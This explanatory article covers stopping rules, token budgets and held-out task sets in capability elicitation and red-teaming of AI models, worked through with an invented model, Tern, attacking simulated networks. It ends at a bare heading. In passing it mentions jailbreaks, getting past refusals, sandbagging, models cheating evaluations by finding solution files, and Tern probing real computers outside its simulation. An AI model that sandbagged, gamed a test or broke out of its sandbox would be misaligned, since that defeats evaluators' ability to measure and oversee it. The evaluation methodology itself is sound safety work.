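# Stopping rules and pre-registered limits in red-teaming and capability elicitation of AI models

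## Eliciting capabilities, red-teaming, and the ways a test can end

Capability elicitation is the use of better prompts, tools, more computation or further training to bring out what a trained AI model can do, so that evaluators can measure it. Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model or its safeguards fail. Evaluators need both because a large model's abilities emerge from training on large amounts of data, and developers cannot always predict which ones will appear, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research survey with contributions from over 100 experts. To find out whether a model can break into a company's network, for example, evaluators have to give it the task and watch. If it fails, they can always try again with a better prompt or more time. A stopping rule is a stated condition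 for ending these attempts.

### Who tests, and what depends on the result

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists common elicitation techniques. Evaluators can prompt the model to break a task into steps, give it a command line or internet access, or have it produce several answers and keep the best. They can also build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. A model that gets only a bare question may therefore score far below what it could do, which is called under-elicitation.

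*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red-teaming from military war games through cybersecurity to language models, and notes that few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. A benchmark gives every model the same fixed tasks, whereas a red team adapts its attacks to the system it is testing, for instance by looking for a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Elicitation mostly tests whether a model *can* do something and red-teaming whether its safeguards stop it, but the two overlap because evaluators have to get past a model's refusals before they can measure a dangerous ability. Developers often give them a "helpful-only" version, which has little or no training to refuse.

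Stopping rules for red-teaming vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier works, 38 on manual red-teaming and 190 on automated methods. Some exercises gave people thirty minutes and others two weeks. Some allowed a fixed number of queries, while others continued until the results converged.

Developers test their own models before release, and government institutes test them too. Nine countries and the European Union work on shared methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which set out its advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026). That document addresses a third group of testers, outside evaluators such as companies, university teams and non-profits like METR. Outside evaluators often have less access to a model than its developer,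 but they may notice things that insiders miss.

Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on these tests, according to Bengio and colleagues. The tests usually inform these decisions through a safety framework, in which a developer commits in advance to add certain protections if a model reaches a certain capability threshold. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Under such a framework, how hard the evaluators try matters in practice because it can determine whether they find that a model reaches the threshold.

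### Two definitions of elicitation

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, released on 10 July 2025, is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's glossary (European Commission, 2025) defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, so that evaluators can accurately measure the full range of them "that can likely be attained". Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are what its set-up allows it to do, such as use tools.

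The International Network defines elicitation more narrowly. Its definition covers only capabilities, and the aim is to measure them "at a level relevant to the evaluation objective". The document's glossary adds that elicitation does not always mean looking for the upper limit.

Much of the difference comes from the purposes of the two documents. The Code's chapter on safety and security deals with the most advanced models and the large-scale harm they might do, where the upper limit is what matters. The International Network writes for evaluators who may also have to tell a business how a model will perform in ordinary use, and it leaves red-teaming out of its scope. Still, the two definitions put the end of the work in different places. Evaluators can write down their objective before they start and check whether they have met it. Nobody can observe directly what a model could "likely"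 attain, so an evaluator who works to the Code's definition has to argue that little remains to be found. (The Code also gives a more concrete minimum, which is to match the means of the relevant misusers.)

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation more strictly, as a procedure that puts an upper bound on what a model might achieve in a given deployment. By this definition, a half-hearted attempt does not count as elicitation at all. Safety decisions need such a bound, but the definition does not provide a way to tell when a procedure has established one.

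### Why failure settles less than success

A model can do a task if some way of using it gets the task done, so one success is enough to prove that it can. No number of failures proves that it can't, because there is no end to the ways of using a model and people keep finding new ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the same point in terms of bounds. A completed task conclusively establishes a lower bound on a model's abilities, but an upper bound needs a further argument about how much effort went into the failed attempts.

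A model can fail a test for many reasons besides a lack of ability. It may have misread the instructions, refused, or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. The company serving the model may also have run it in a degraded form. Red-teaming results are similarly ambiguous, and Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources.

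Even the wording of the instructions can affect the results of red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real red-teaming exercises, rewrote them into 45 versions, and gave each version to the same AI attacker, which made a total of 22,500 attacks on five models. Short and long instructions led to more successful attacks than medium-length ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they explicitly defined harm. The attacker was an AI, so the pattern may not hold for human teams. But the experiment shows that counting attempts or hours doesn't fully measure effort, because rewriting an instruction takes almost no work and can change the result.

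A successful result can also mislead. A model may score without doing the task, by finding a solution file in the test environment or looking up the answer online. Evaluators may also tune their prompts on the same questions they use for scoring, which overstates how well the model would do on new ones. And an ability shown in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. Evaluators can check for the first two problems by reading the records of the runs and keeping some tasks unseen, but no comparable check can prove that a model that fails a task is unable to do it.

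### Six ways to stop

An invented case makes the choices easier to compare. Suppose that a developer has trained a model called Tern and wants to know how well it can break into computer networks. The test consists of 100 simulated company networks. In each one Tern has to get from an outside connection to a protected file without human help. The developer's safety framework sets the threshold at 50: if Tern can solve 50 or more of the networks, the developer may release it only with identity checks on users and close monitoring. With a plain prompt and one attempt at each network, Tern solves 18. A scaffold with a command line and a notebook brings the score to 31, and two weeks of work on the prompts bring it to 38. (The version for the public also refuses to help with break-ins, and a separate red team is trying to get round those refusals.)

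The score is below the threshold and has been rising. The evaluators could end the test for any of six reasons.

| Reason for stopping | Example | What the evaluators can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Target reached | Tern solves its fiftieth network. | Tern has the ability, at least in simulation. |
| Plateau | Three more rewrites of the prompt add one network between them. | These methods have little more to give. |
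| Estimate precise enough | Repeated runs put the score at 38, give or take 3. | This set-up scores about 38. |
| Effort matches a real misuser's | The team has spent the two months and 20,000 dollars that it thinks a small criminal gang could afford. | Such a gang would probably do no better at present. |
| Budget ran out | The contract ends on Friday. | The team did not cross the threshold with what it tried. |
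| Test became unsafe | Tern begins to probe real computers outside the simulation, and the team cuts the connection. | The test was a hazard, and Tern's limit is still unknown. |

Reaching the target gives the firmest conclusion, if the target was the right one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether a user could do anything with it. The reports also rarely compare the result with what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search. Tern's target avoids part of this objection, because solving a network means completing a break-in, not just producing forbidden text.

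A plateau, the range in which more effort no longer raises the score noticeably, depends on the methods in use as well as on the model. Tern's score might have levelled off at 18 if nobody had thought of building a scaffold. The International Network advises evaluators to run several trials of each test item and to calculate beforehand how many items they need. This reduces the error from chance but doesn't correct for poor elicitation, such as a bad prompt, so a precise score can still be wrong.

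A red team that aims to match potential misusers has to compare its labour and skill with theirs, rather than find everything the model could ever do. Redwood Research makes this comparison by treating the red team as a stand-in for the human adversary. In its example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and its members are probably more skilled. The same team could not stand in for everyone who might experiment with a model that anyone can download.

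Many tests end when they reach a budget, which may limit tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), attempts, staff hours, money or days. How testers divide that budget is also a choice of method. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on machine-learning research with both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Each set totals about 32 hours, but many short runs favour a model that sometimes gets lucky early, while a few long runs favour one that can make use of more time.

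Unlike the other five ways a test can end, stopping for safety has little to do with how much the evaluators have learned. Bengio and colleagues note that a test for dangerous capabilities might require evaluators to prompt a model to engage in dangerous activities, such as certain tasks in weapons development. In such a case, the next, stronger attempt may be both the most informative and too dangerous to make.

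Evaluators can combine these reasons for stopping. Tern's evaluators might plan to stop at 50 solved networks, at a plateau or after eight weeks, whichever comes first. A reader of their report then needs to know which condition ended the test, because a result below 50 supports a different degree of confidence if the eight weeks ran out than if the score had gone a month without improving.

### Two errors, and who pays for them

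Suppose the team stops at 38 and the developer releases Tern without the extra checks. Six weeks later a hobbyist publishes a better scaffold, and Tern solves 55. The evaluators stopped too early, and the people harmed are mostly the owners of networks that someone now breaks into. They had no part in the decision. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, because many harms from AI fall on third parties and companies may therefore have too little incentive to spend money on preventing them.

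The opposite error is escalation without limit. Escalation means moving to a stronger or more resource-intensive method after a weaker one has failed or left the question open. It takes staff time and computation, and outside evaluators are often short of both. It can also delay a model's release, and a developer that waits for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Users are also worse off if the test leads to restrictions that the real risk did not justify.

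Past a certain point, the test also stops measuring what the evaluators meant to measure. If they train Tern for months on network break-ins, they may be teaching the model a new ability. Redwood Research remarks that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably be trained to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Such a result would reveal little about the model before that training. It could still matter if real misusers can do the same training, so the limit on escalation depends heavily on which misusers the evaluators have in mind.

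A developer can also stop testing before it knows whether a model has a dangerous capability, and act as if it does. Several companies did this in 2025, releasing new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This protects third parties without endless testing, but may make the model less useful to legitimate users.

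Those who decide when to stop testing have different incentives. A developer that runs its own tests pays for every extra week but bears only part of the harm if they end too soon, so it is likely to err towards stopping early unless reputation or the law gives it reason to continue. An outside evaluator whose standing depends on striking findings may lean towards one more attempt. With Tern at 38, the developer could honestly call the last few days a plateau while the evaluator, just as honestly, called them a pause. This room for interpretation is one reason to fix the plan before the results come in. The practice is known as pre-registration, and the International Network counts it as best practice.

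## Token and compute limits within a test run

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use in a single run. The count often includes what the model reads as well as what it writes, so an agent working with tools uses tokens on its commands, the computer's replies and its own reasoning. The testing software counts the tokens and stops the run at the limit. If Tern, the invented model from the example above, is halfway through breaking into a simulated network then, the evaluators record a failure.

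### What a failure at the limit means

Such a failure is what statisticians call a censored result, because the run ended before its outcome was known. A medical study that ends after five years can show only that the surviving patients lived for at least five years. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, treat unfinished answers from language models in the same way. They set a limit of 4,096 tokens and repeatedly asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One run gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. In another, the model made a division error and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still trying small primes when it reached the limit. An ordinary score would count the last two runs alike, even though the wrong answer shows that the model can make this mistake and the unfinished one shows only that the run needed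 more than 4,096 tokens.

Leaving unfinished runs out of the score distorts it in a different way, because the limit affects which runs are counted. Suppose Tern finishes its work on 40 of the 100 networks within the limit and reaches the protected file in 38 of them. Its success rate on finished runs is 95%, even though it broke into only 38 of the 100 networks.

Sometimes a model fails a task only because of the token limit. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six hacking tasks that would each take a human expert more than eight hours. With 2.5 million tokens per run, the model solved five of the six on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

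At other times, more tokens don't change the outcome. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the researchers let runs continue after they hit a limit of 5 million tokens. Some improved substantially, but the agents still fell short of the researchers' standard, which was the same model's score when answering the questions directly. One agent had submitted a partial file of 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. When a run fails at its token limit, evaluators therefore can't tell whether more tokens would have led to success, and they need to record why each run ended as well as whether it succeeded.

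### One long attempt or many short ones

With a limit of 50 million tokens for one network, the evaluators could give Tern one run of 50 million tokens or 50 runs of a million tokens each. Many short runs favour a model that sometimes succeeds by luck, and a simple formula shows how much luck can increase its chance of success.

Suppose that a short run succeeds with probability p and that the runs do not influence one another. The chance that all k runs fail is (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

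1 − (1−p)^k

If Tern has a 2% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. In ten attempts it is about 18%, so a team that stopped at ten would most likely see no success and might conclude that Tern can't do the task.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out. If a broken tool ruins one of Tern's runs, it will probably ruin the other 49. The formula also applies to only one task at a time. Suppose each attempt by Tern has a 20% chance of solving any of ten networks and no chance of solving the other 90. Its average success rate is 2%, from which the formula predicts that 50 attempts at each network will solve 64 of them, but they will solve only about ten. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that using the average overstates how much repeated attempts help whenever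 tasks differ in difficulty.

Returns from extra attempts diminish faster across a mixed set of tasks than on a single task. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, every 34 or so additional attempts halve the chance that it has failed every time. But if a test contains many very hard tasks, halving the number of unsolved tasks means multiplying the total number of attempts each time, according to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026). Tasks the model has no chance of solving stay unsolved however many attempts it makes.

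Evaluators also have to estimate p from a limited number of runs. Putting the observed rate straight into the formula gives a biased result, as simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm. The standard correction uses the recorded runs directly. If Tern succeeded in 2 of 100 runs, evaluators calculate the share of all possible sets of 50 of those runs that contain at least one success. That share is 1 − (50 × 49)/(100 × 99), or about 75%, while the uncorrected formula gives 64%.

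Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds makes sense for a break-in, because the attacker can see which attempt worked. It makes much less sense for medical advice, because a patient given ten different answers may be unable to tell which is best.

### What AISI found when it raised the limits

In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular published tests with much larger budgets than usual, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones.

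McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the test beyond hacking in a larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They ran each model on every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without. When a run grew long, the software replaced its earlier parts with a summary so that the model could continue. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a second model ended the run if the first kept submitting the same answer. The researchers added AISI's earlier data on 71 short hacking tasks and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

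Evaluators can use such runs to draw a capability curve, which plots a model's score against the number of tokens it was allowed. They record the token count at which each run first succeeded, then calculate the share of runs that had succeeded within each budget. A single set of runs to 10 million tokens therefore also provides scores for 1 million and 5 million.

The table shows how much the models gained from budgets larger than published tests usually allow. Its last column compares one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

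| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Average gain beyond the usual limit | Solved by one long run, and by ten short ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 66%, 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 67%, 70% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 63%, 65% |
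| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 42%, 61% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 50%, 78% |

The two large gains are uncertain by ten points or more in either direction, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems. Still, the results differ too much between benchmarks to support a single rule such as "always allow ten times more". Splitting the budget helped a great deal on the expert questions and the medical conversations, but much less on long tasks. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

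AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, reports gains that look larger. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and raising it to 5 million improved performance on Humanity's Last Exam by about 22%. The software figure is compatible with the small gains in the table because it starts from a much lower budget. At least with this scaffold, an evaluator who limits software tasks to 1 million tokens will substantially underestimate performance, but raising a limit of 7 or 16 million will add little.

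### Why the longest tasks fail first

Longer tasks usually need more tokens. AISI compared how long a skilled human takes to complete a task with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The number of tokens follows a power law in human time, with a fitted exponent between roughly 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

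AISI adds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. These figures are best read as loose orders of magnitude, because they rise more steeply than the fitted exponent allows. Even at an exponent of 1.0, a 40-hour task would need only 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which is millions rather than billions.

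A fixed token limit can be enough for a full attempt at short tasks but cut off long ones. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The limit therefore affects the time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of progress, which is the length of task (in human time) that a model can complete with a given reliability. At AISI's chosen reliability of 80%, the most capable models it had tested had an estimated horizon on short hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the fitted trend on a logarithmic scale was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which makes the horizon's doubling time a little over a third shorter.

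The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Human time is also only loosely related to token use, and the relationship may weaken as models become more efficient. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. This result is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon at the same limit, and it shows how much these estimates depend on the curve AISI fits and the models it includes.

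### When more tokens stop helping

On HealthBench, all six models reached a plateau within the benchmark's usual budget of 16,000 tokens, which makes it the clearest counterexample to the claim that more computation brings out more ability. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

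Raising the token limit has also brought little benefit in some hacking tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise by members of the International Network in which doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. One of the two models often reached the limit but used the extra tokens badly, repeating nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55% of its runs. The participants advised evaluators to try a comparable model at several limits beforehand and to set the final limit past the point of diminishing returns.

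AISI is developing a similar idea under the name "minimum informative budget". Evaluators raise the token limit until the model's reach, the share of tasks it can solve reproducibly, stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues count a task only if at least two separate runs solve it. A failure at or above that budget would be better evidence that the model lacks the ability than a failure below it. An advantage of this stopping rule is that each model's results determine how much effort it gets. An older model that gets stuck early needs few tokens, while a newer one that keeps solving tasks gets more.

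It is hard to decide when the curve is flat. McFadyen and colleagues call it a plateau when the score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which they estimate from the last doubling of the budget. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so the last doubling must add less than about 0.3 points. Two extra successes in that doubling would rule out a plateau on a test with 100 tasks and five runs of each, and one would be enough on FrontierMath's 12 problems. The researchers use this threshold to describe their curves, and it would be fragile as a rule for ending a test.

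Evaluators can also mistake a flat stretch in the scores for a ceiling when the next task needs far more tokens than the last one. For example, an evaluator who counts only complete attacks on The Last Ones would record a score of zero at budgets of 5, 10 and 20 million tokens, even though some models could finish the attack with a larger budget. Counting the 32 steps separately would show that the models were still getting further along the chain.

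Almost none of the HealthBench runs used their full budget of 10 million tokens. At least 99.5% ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, so the plateau in scores is weak evidence of what 10 million tokens of productive work could achieve. Ten short runs also did much better than one long run with the same total budget when the researchers counted only the best of the ten results. A patient could not easily pick out that result, but the comparison shows that one long run had not exhausted what the models could do.

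In other cases a plateau may occur because the agent sticks to its first plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents tasked with improving other AI models by further training. On a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens or so added only 2.1 points. On harder problems the agents kept refining their initial strategy when they needed a different one. More tokens would not have fixed that, but a better prompt or scaffold might have, so the problem belongs in the next stage of elicitation.

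The opposite problem is that performance may never plateau. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that their solutions kept improving throughout. The gains shrank, however, and beyond a certain point a long run did no better than independent fresh starts. An evaluator waiting for such a curve to flatten would have to stop for some other reason, such as cost.

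For Tern, a plateau would be convincing only if it held over a tenfold increase in tokens, not just a doubling. It should appear in partial progress through the networks as well as in completed break-ins, and starting new runs should work no better than extending existing ones. The evaluators would also have to confirm that the failed runs had used the extra tokens. Even then, a budget large enough for Tern may be too small for its successor, since newer models often gain more from additional tokens.

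### A fixed limit or a whole curve

AISI keeps a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons, partly so that it can compare models from different years. Without the limit, success rates are so high that horizons "become impossible to calculate". AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do, and elsewhere it has raised its limits as models improved. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it used 2.5 million tokens for easier hacking tasks, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for simulated attacks on whole networks. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million.

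Cost is the other argument. A run with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five runs of each of its 71 hacking tasks would cost around $3,500 per model, which a government institute or a large developer can easily afford. But the total grows with the number of models, benchmarks and set-ups. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of one public comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks at $40,000, for 21,730 runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens. It introduces optstop, a tool for ending repeated trials once an estimate is precise enough.

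Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This cost is high at very small token budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible limit for someone who wants the most successes for the money. It is less suitable for testing whether a model can do something dangerous at all, because it could cut off a rare late success, which may be what the evaluators are looking for.

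Reporting a curve of success rate against token limit preserves more information than reporting the rate at a single limit. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it across a safety threshold. A reader who sees only the 5% figure would have no reason to suspect this. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues surveyed, 42 did not state a token limit at all.

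A curve also answers most of the argument about comparison, because evaluators can run every model to 50 million tokens and still read off its score at 2.5 million. However, METR (2026) notes in a review of ways to measure ability that an agent may work differently if it knows its budget, just as a person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's. The score after 2.5 million tokens of a long run may then differ from the score in a run capped at that length. METR says the size of this effect is unclear. Evaluators could check it by running a few tasks both ways.

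If the evaluators have the budget for the longer runs, they should report Tern's curve and mark the standard limit on it. Otherwise, a single score is still useful for comparing models, provided they state the limit and how many runs reached it. But when many of Tern's failures are censored and its curve is still rising, a score of 38 is not a good reason to tell the developer that Tern is below the threshold of 50.

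## When to stop improving prompts, tools and training

A larger token budget does little to help a model that has misread its instructions or whose tools keep crashing. Evaluators try to fix such problems by running the model on some tasks, reading the records of the failed runs, changing the prompt, the tools or the model's training, and running it again. This loop has no natural stopping point, because a model that gets past one obstacle usually meets another.

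Reading transcripts of failed attempts takes a long time because a single transcript may fill dozens of pages. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic analysis of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests, which found refusals and faulty tool use. Scores alone would not have distinguished these problems from ordinary failures.

UK AISI's elicitation protocol, published in July 2025, is a checklist for running the loop as an experiment. Before changing anything, researchers measure a baseline score, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot. They then look for "egregious failures" and fix them, check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. They report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues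 don't repeat the failures. Exhausting the useful prompting techniques, as the protocol instructs, is a sound aim but a poor rule for deciding when to stop.

In March 2024, METR published guidelines with a much more explicit rule. It depends on why the model fails.

### Spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs

METR wants to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without evaluators having to do all of it. It first trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best available scaffold, with at least a command line, room to reason and a way to manage long tasks. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, it uses the one that scores highest. It then sorts the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them.

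A *spurious* failure has little to do with the model's ability, and a small change will fix it on almost any task. For example, the software may have cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds or submitted its answer without checking it, even though it had plenty of tokens left.

A "real" failure (the quotation marks are METR's) has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more work would help. For example, the model might reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or fail to use something it read earlier.

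A *trade-off* is a problem that evaluators could easily fix on one task, but the fix might hurt performance on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but could make it careless on others.

Evaluators have to deal with spurious failures even in the final test. They can repair the fault and rerun the task, correct the slip and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. They try to fix real failures on a separate set of development tasks, but leave any that occur in the final test uncorrected. They can either treat trade-offs like spurious failures, or look for a general fix on the development tasks and accept whatever failures remain.

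Evaluators who count a refusal as a success assume that a little more training would probably remove the refusal, so a misuser who could do that training would soon get past it. However, this may credit the model with something it has never done.

### The condition for ending development

Under METR's rule, evaluators keep working on the development tasks until they meet two conditions. First, they must have fixed or patched every spurious failure. Second, they must have either addressed all the major types of failure, or fixed the five most important causes and found that new types still keep emerging. They run the held-out test set only after meeting both conditions.

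Tern's evaluators have already broken the last part of this rule by spending two weeks rewriting prompts against the same 100 simulated networks they scored the model on. Those networks are now useful only for development. Suppose the team builds 100 new ones for the final test, then reads the 62 development runs that failed.

| Why the run failed | Runs | Class | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|---|---|
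| Tern misunderstands how access rights carry over between computers | 19 | Real | Train it on examples, with little effect |
| It checks every step and runs out of tokens | 14 | Trade-off | Ask it to check only the steps it can't undo |
| It loses a password it found earlier | 11 | Real | Make the scaffold store passwords automatically |
| It waits for permission from a person who isn't there | 8 | Spurious | State in the prompt that it is working alone |
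| The scoring program rejects the right file because of a stray space | 3 | Spurious | Correct the program |
| Several rarer causes | 7 | Real | Nothing for now |

These changes raise the development score from 38 to 49. Tern now gets far enough into the networks to set off intrusion alarms, which no earlier run had done. The team has addressed the five main causes of failure and a new one has appeared, so the team can stop under the rule. Tern solves 41 of the 100 new networks. Four of the 59 failures are spurious, and the team counts them as successes, which brings the total to 45.

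The clause about five causes keeps evaluators from having to continue indefinitely, but METR gives no reason for choosing five. "Addressed" is also loosely defined. A real failure counts as addressed once the team has made a good-faith attempt to fix it, even if the attempt doesn't work, and METR sets no minimum for how long the team must try. The 19 runs with access rights therefore count as addressed, although Tern still fails at them.

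Another difficulty is that new types of failure often appear because the model is getting further. Tern's alarms are a sign of such progress, and the last round of fixes added 11 networks. METR's rule lets the team stop here, although a team waiting for a plateau would have continued. The report should at least state how much the last round of changes added, so readers can tell whether the changes had stopped producing gains.

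### METR's practice since 2024

When METR published the guidelines, it warned that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way. It also had not tested whether the three classes are natural groups or respond to fixes as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

METR's current procedure keeps part of the plan. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small set of development tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set, for about 1,000 runs in all. Software and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review these before settling the scores. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to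 two weeks.

This description has nothing like the clause about five causes, and it doesn't mention trade-offs. Staff seem to use their own judgement to decide when a scaffold is good enough, within whatever time they have. So the 2024 text is still a useful model for writing such a rule, but METR's recent results are not evidence that the text's stopping condition works.

### Why some tasks must stay unseen

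The separation between development and test tasks guards against a bias that arises even when everyone is careful. Suppose a team tries ten set-ups on the same 50 tasks, and that each set-up would solve 30% of such tasks in the long run. By chance, some will score higher than others. The standard deviation of a score is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of the ten will score around

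30% + 1.54 × 6.5% ≈ 40%

The team would report a gain of ten points over the average set-up, and on fresh tasks it would vanish. (The calculation assumes that the scores vary independently. If the same easy tasks fall to every set-up and the same hard ones defeat them all, the scores will lie closer together and the bias will be smaller.)

An inflated score errs on the side of caution in a safety test, but it also distorts the decision to stop. With 20 equally good set-ups, the best would score about 42% by chance, so the top score keeps rising as the team tries more set-ups, even if none is better than the others. The team may also keep a lucky set-up and discard one that is actually better.

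The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts tuning on the reported tasks among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that don't overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, which evaluators use to try things by hand and see how the model behaves
- a tuning set with 70–80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts and settings
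- an evaluation set with 20–30%, which they use once, for the final score, and don't look at before then.

These proportions would have left about 25 of the original 100 networks for Tern's final score, which is too few. If Tern's true success rate is 38%, a single run at each of 25 networks has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, too wide to distinguish 38% from the threshold of 50%. With 100 networks, the margin is half as wide.

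The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks in the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more than their share. If the collection of tasks is very large, a much smaller share is enough for tuning. METR reverses the Network's suggested split, using a small development set and a larger test set. When the final score determines whether a model needs extra safeguards, METR's proportions seem better, provided the development tasks are varied enough to reveal the main causes of failure. As a further precaution, METR's companion protocol for testing autonomous abilities uses public tasks for development and unpublished ones for testing.

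METR makes one exception to keeping the test set separate, which is that evaluators may fix spurious failures after seeing the test runs. This could reintroduce bias, because a team that fixes failed test runs one by one is in effect tuning on the test set. That bias would at least raise the score rather than lower it, which is the safer error for a safety decision.

A held-out set also can't reveal under-elicitation, since it tests only the set-up that the team chose.

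### The log of discarded settings

The International Network asks evaluators to record each change they make during tuning, with the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also keep a list of the settings they tried and discarded, and label each run's records so that a reader can tell debugging, tuning and the final test apart.

The list of discarded settings matters because the bias grows with the number of settings tried. In the example above, the best of three equally good set-ups would score about 35% or 36%, against 40% for the best of ten. A reader who sees only the winning score can't tell how much of it is due to luck. Readers can also use the log to see how widely the team searched, for instance whether Tern's evaluators tried 30 prompts that differ by a few words and never changed the scaffold.

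### Attestation and the second team

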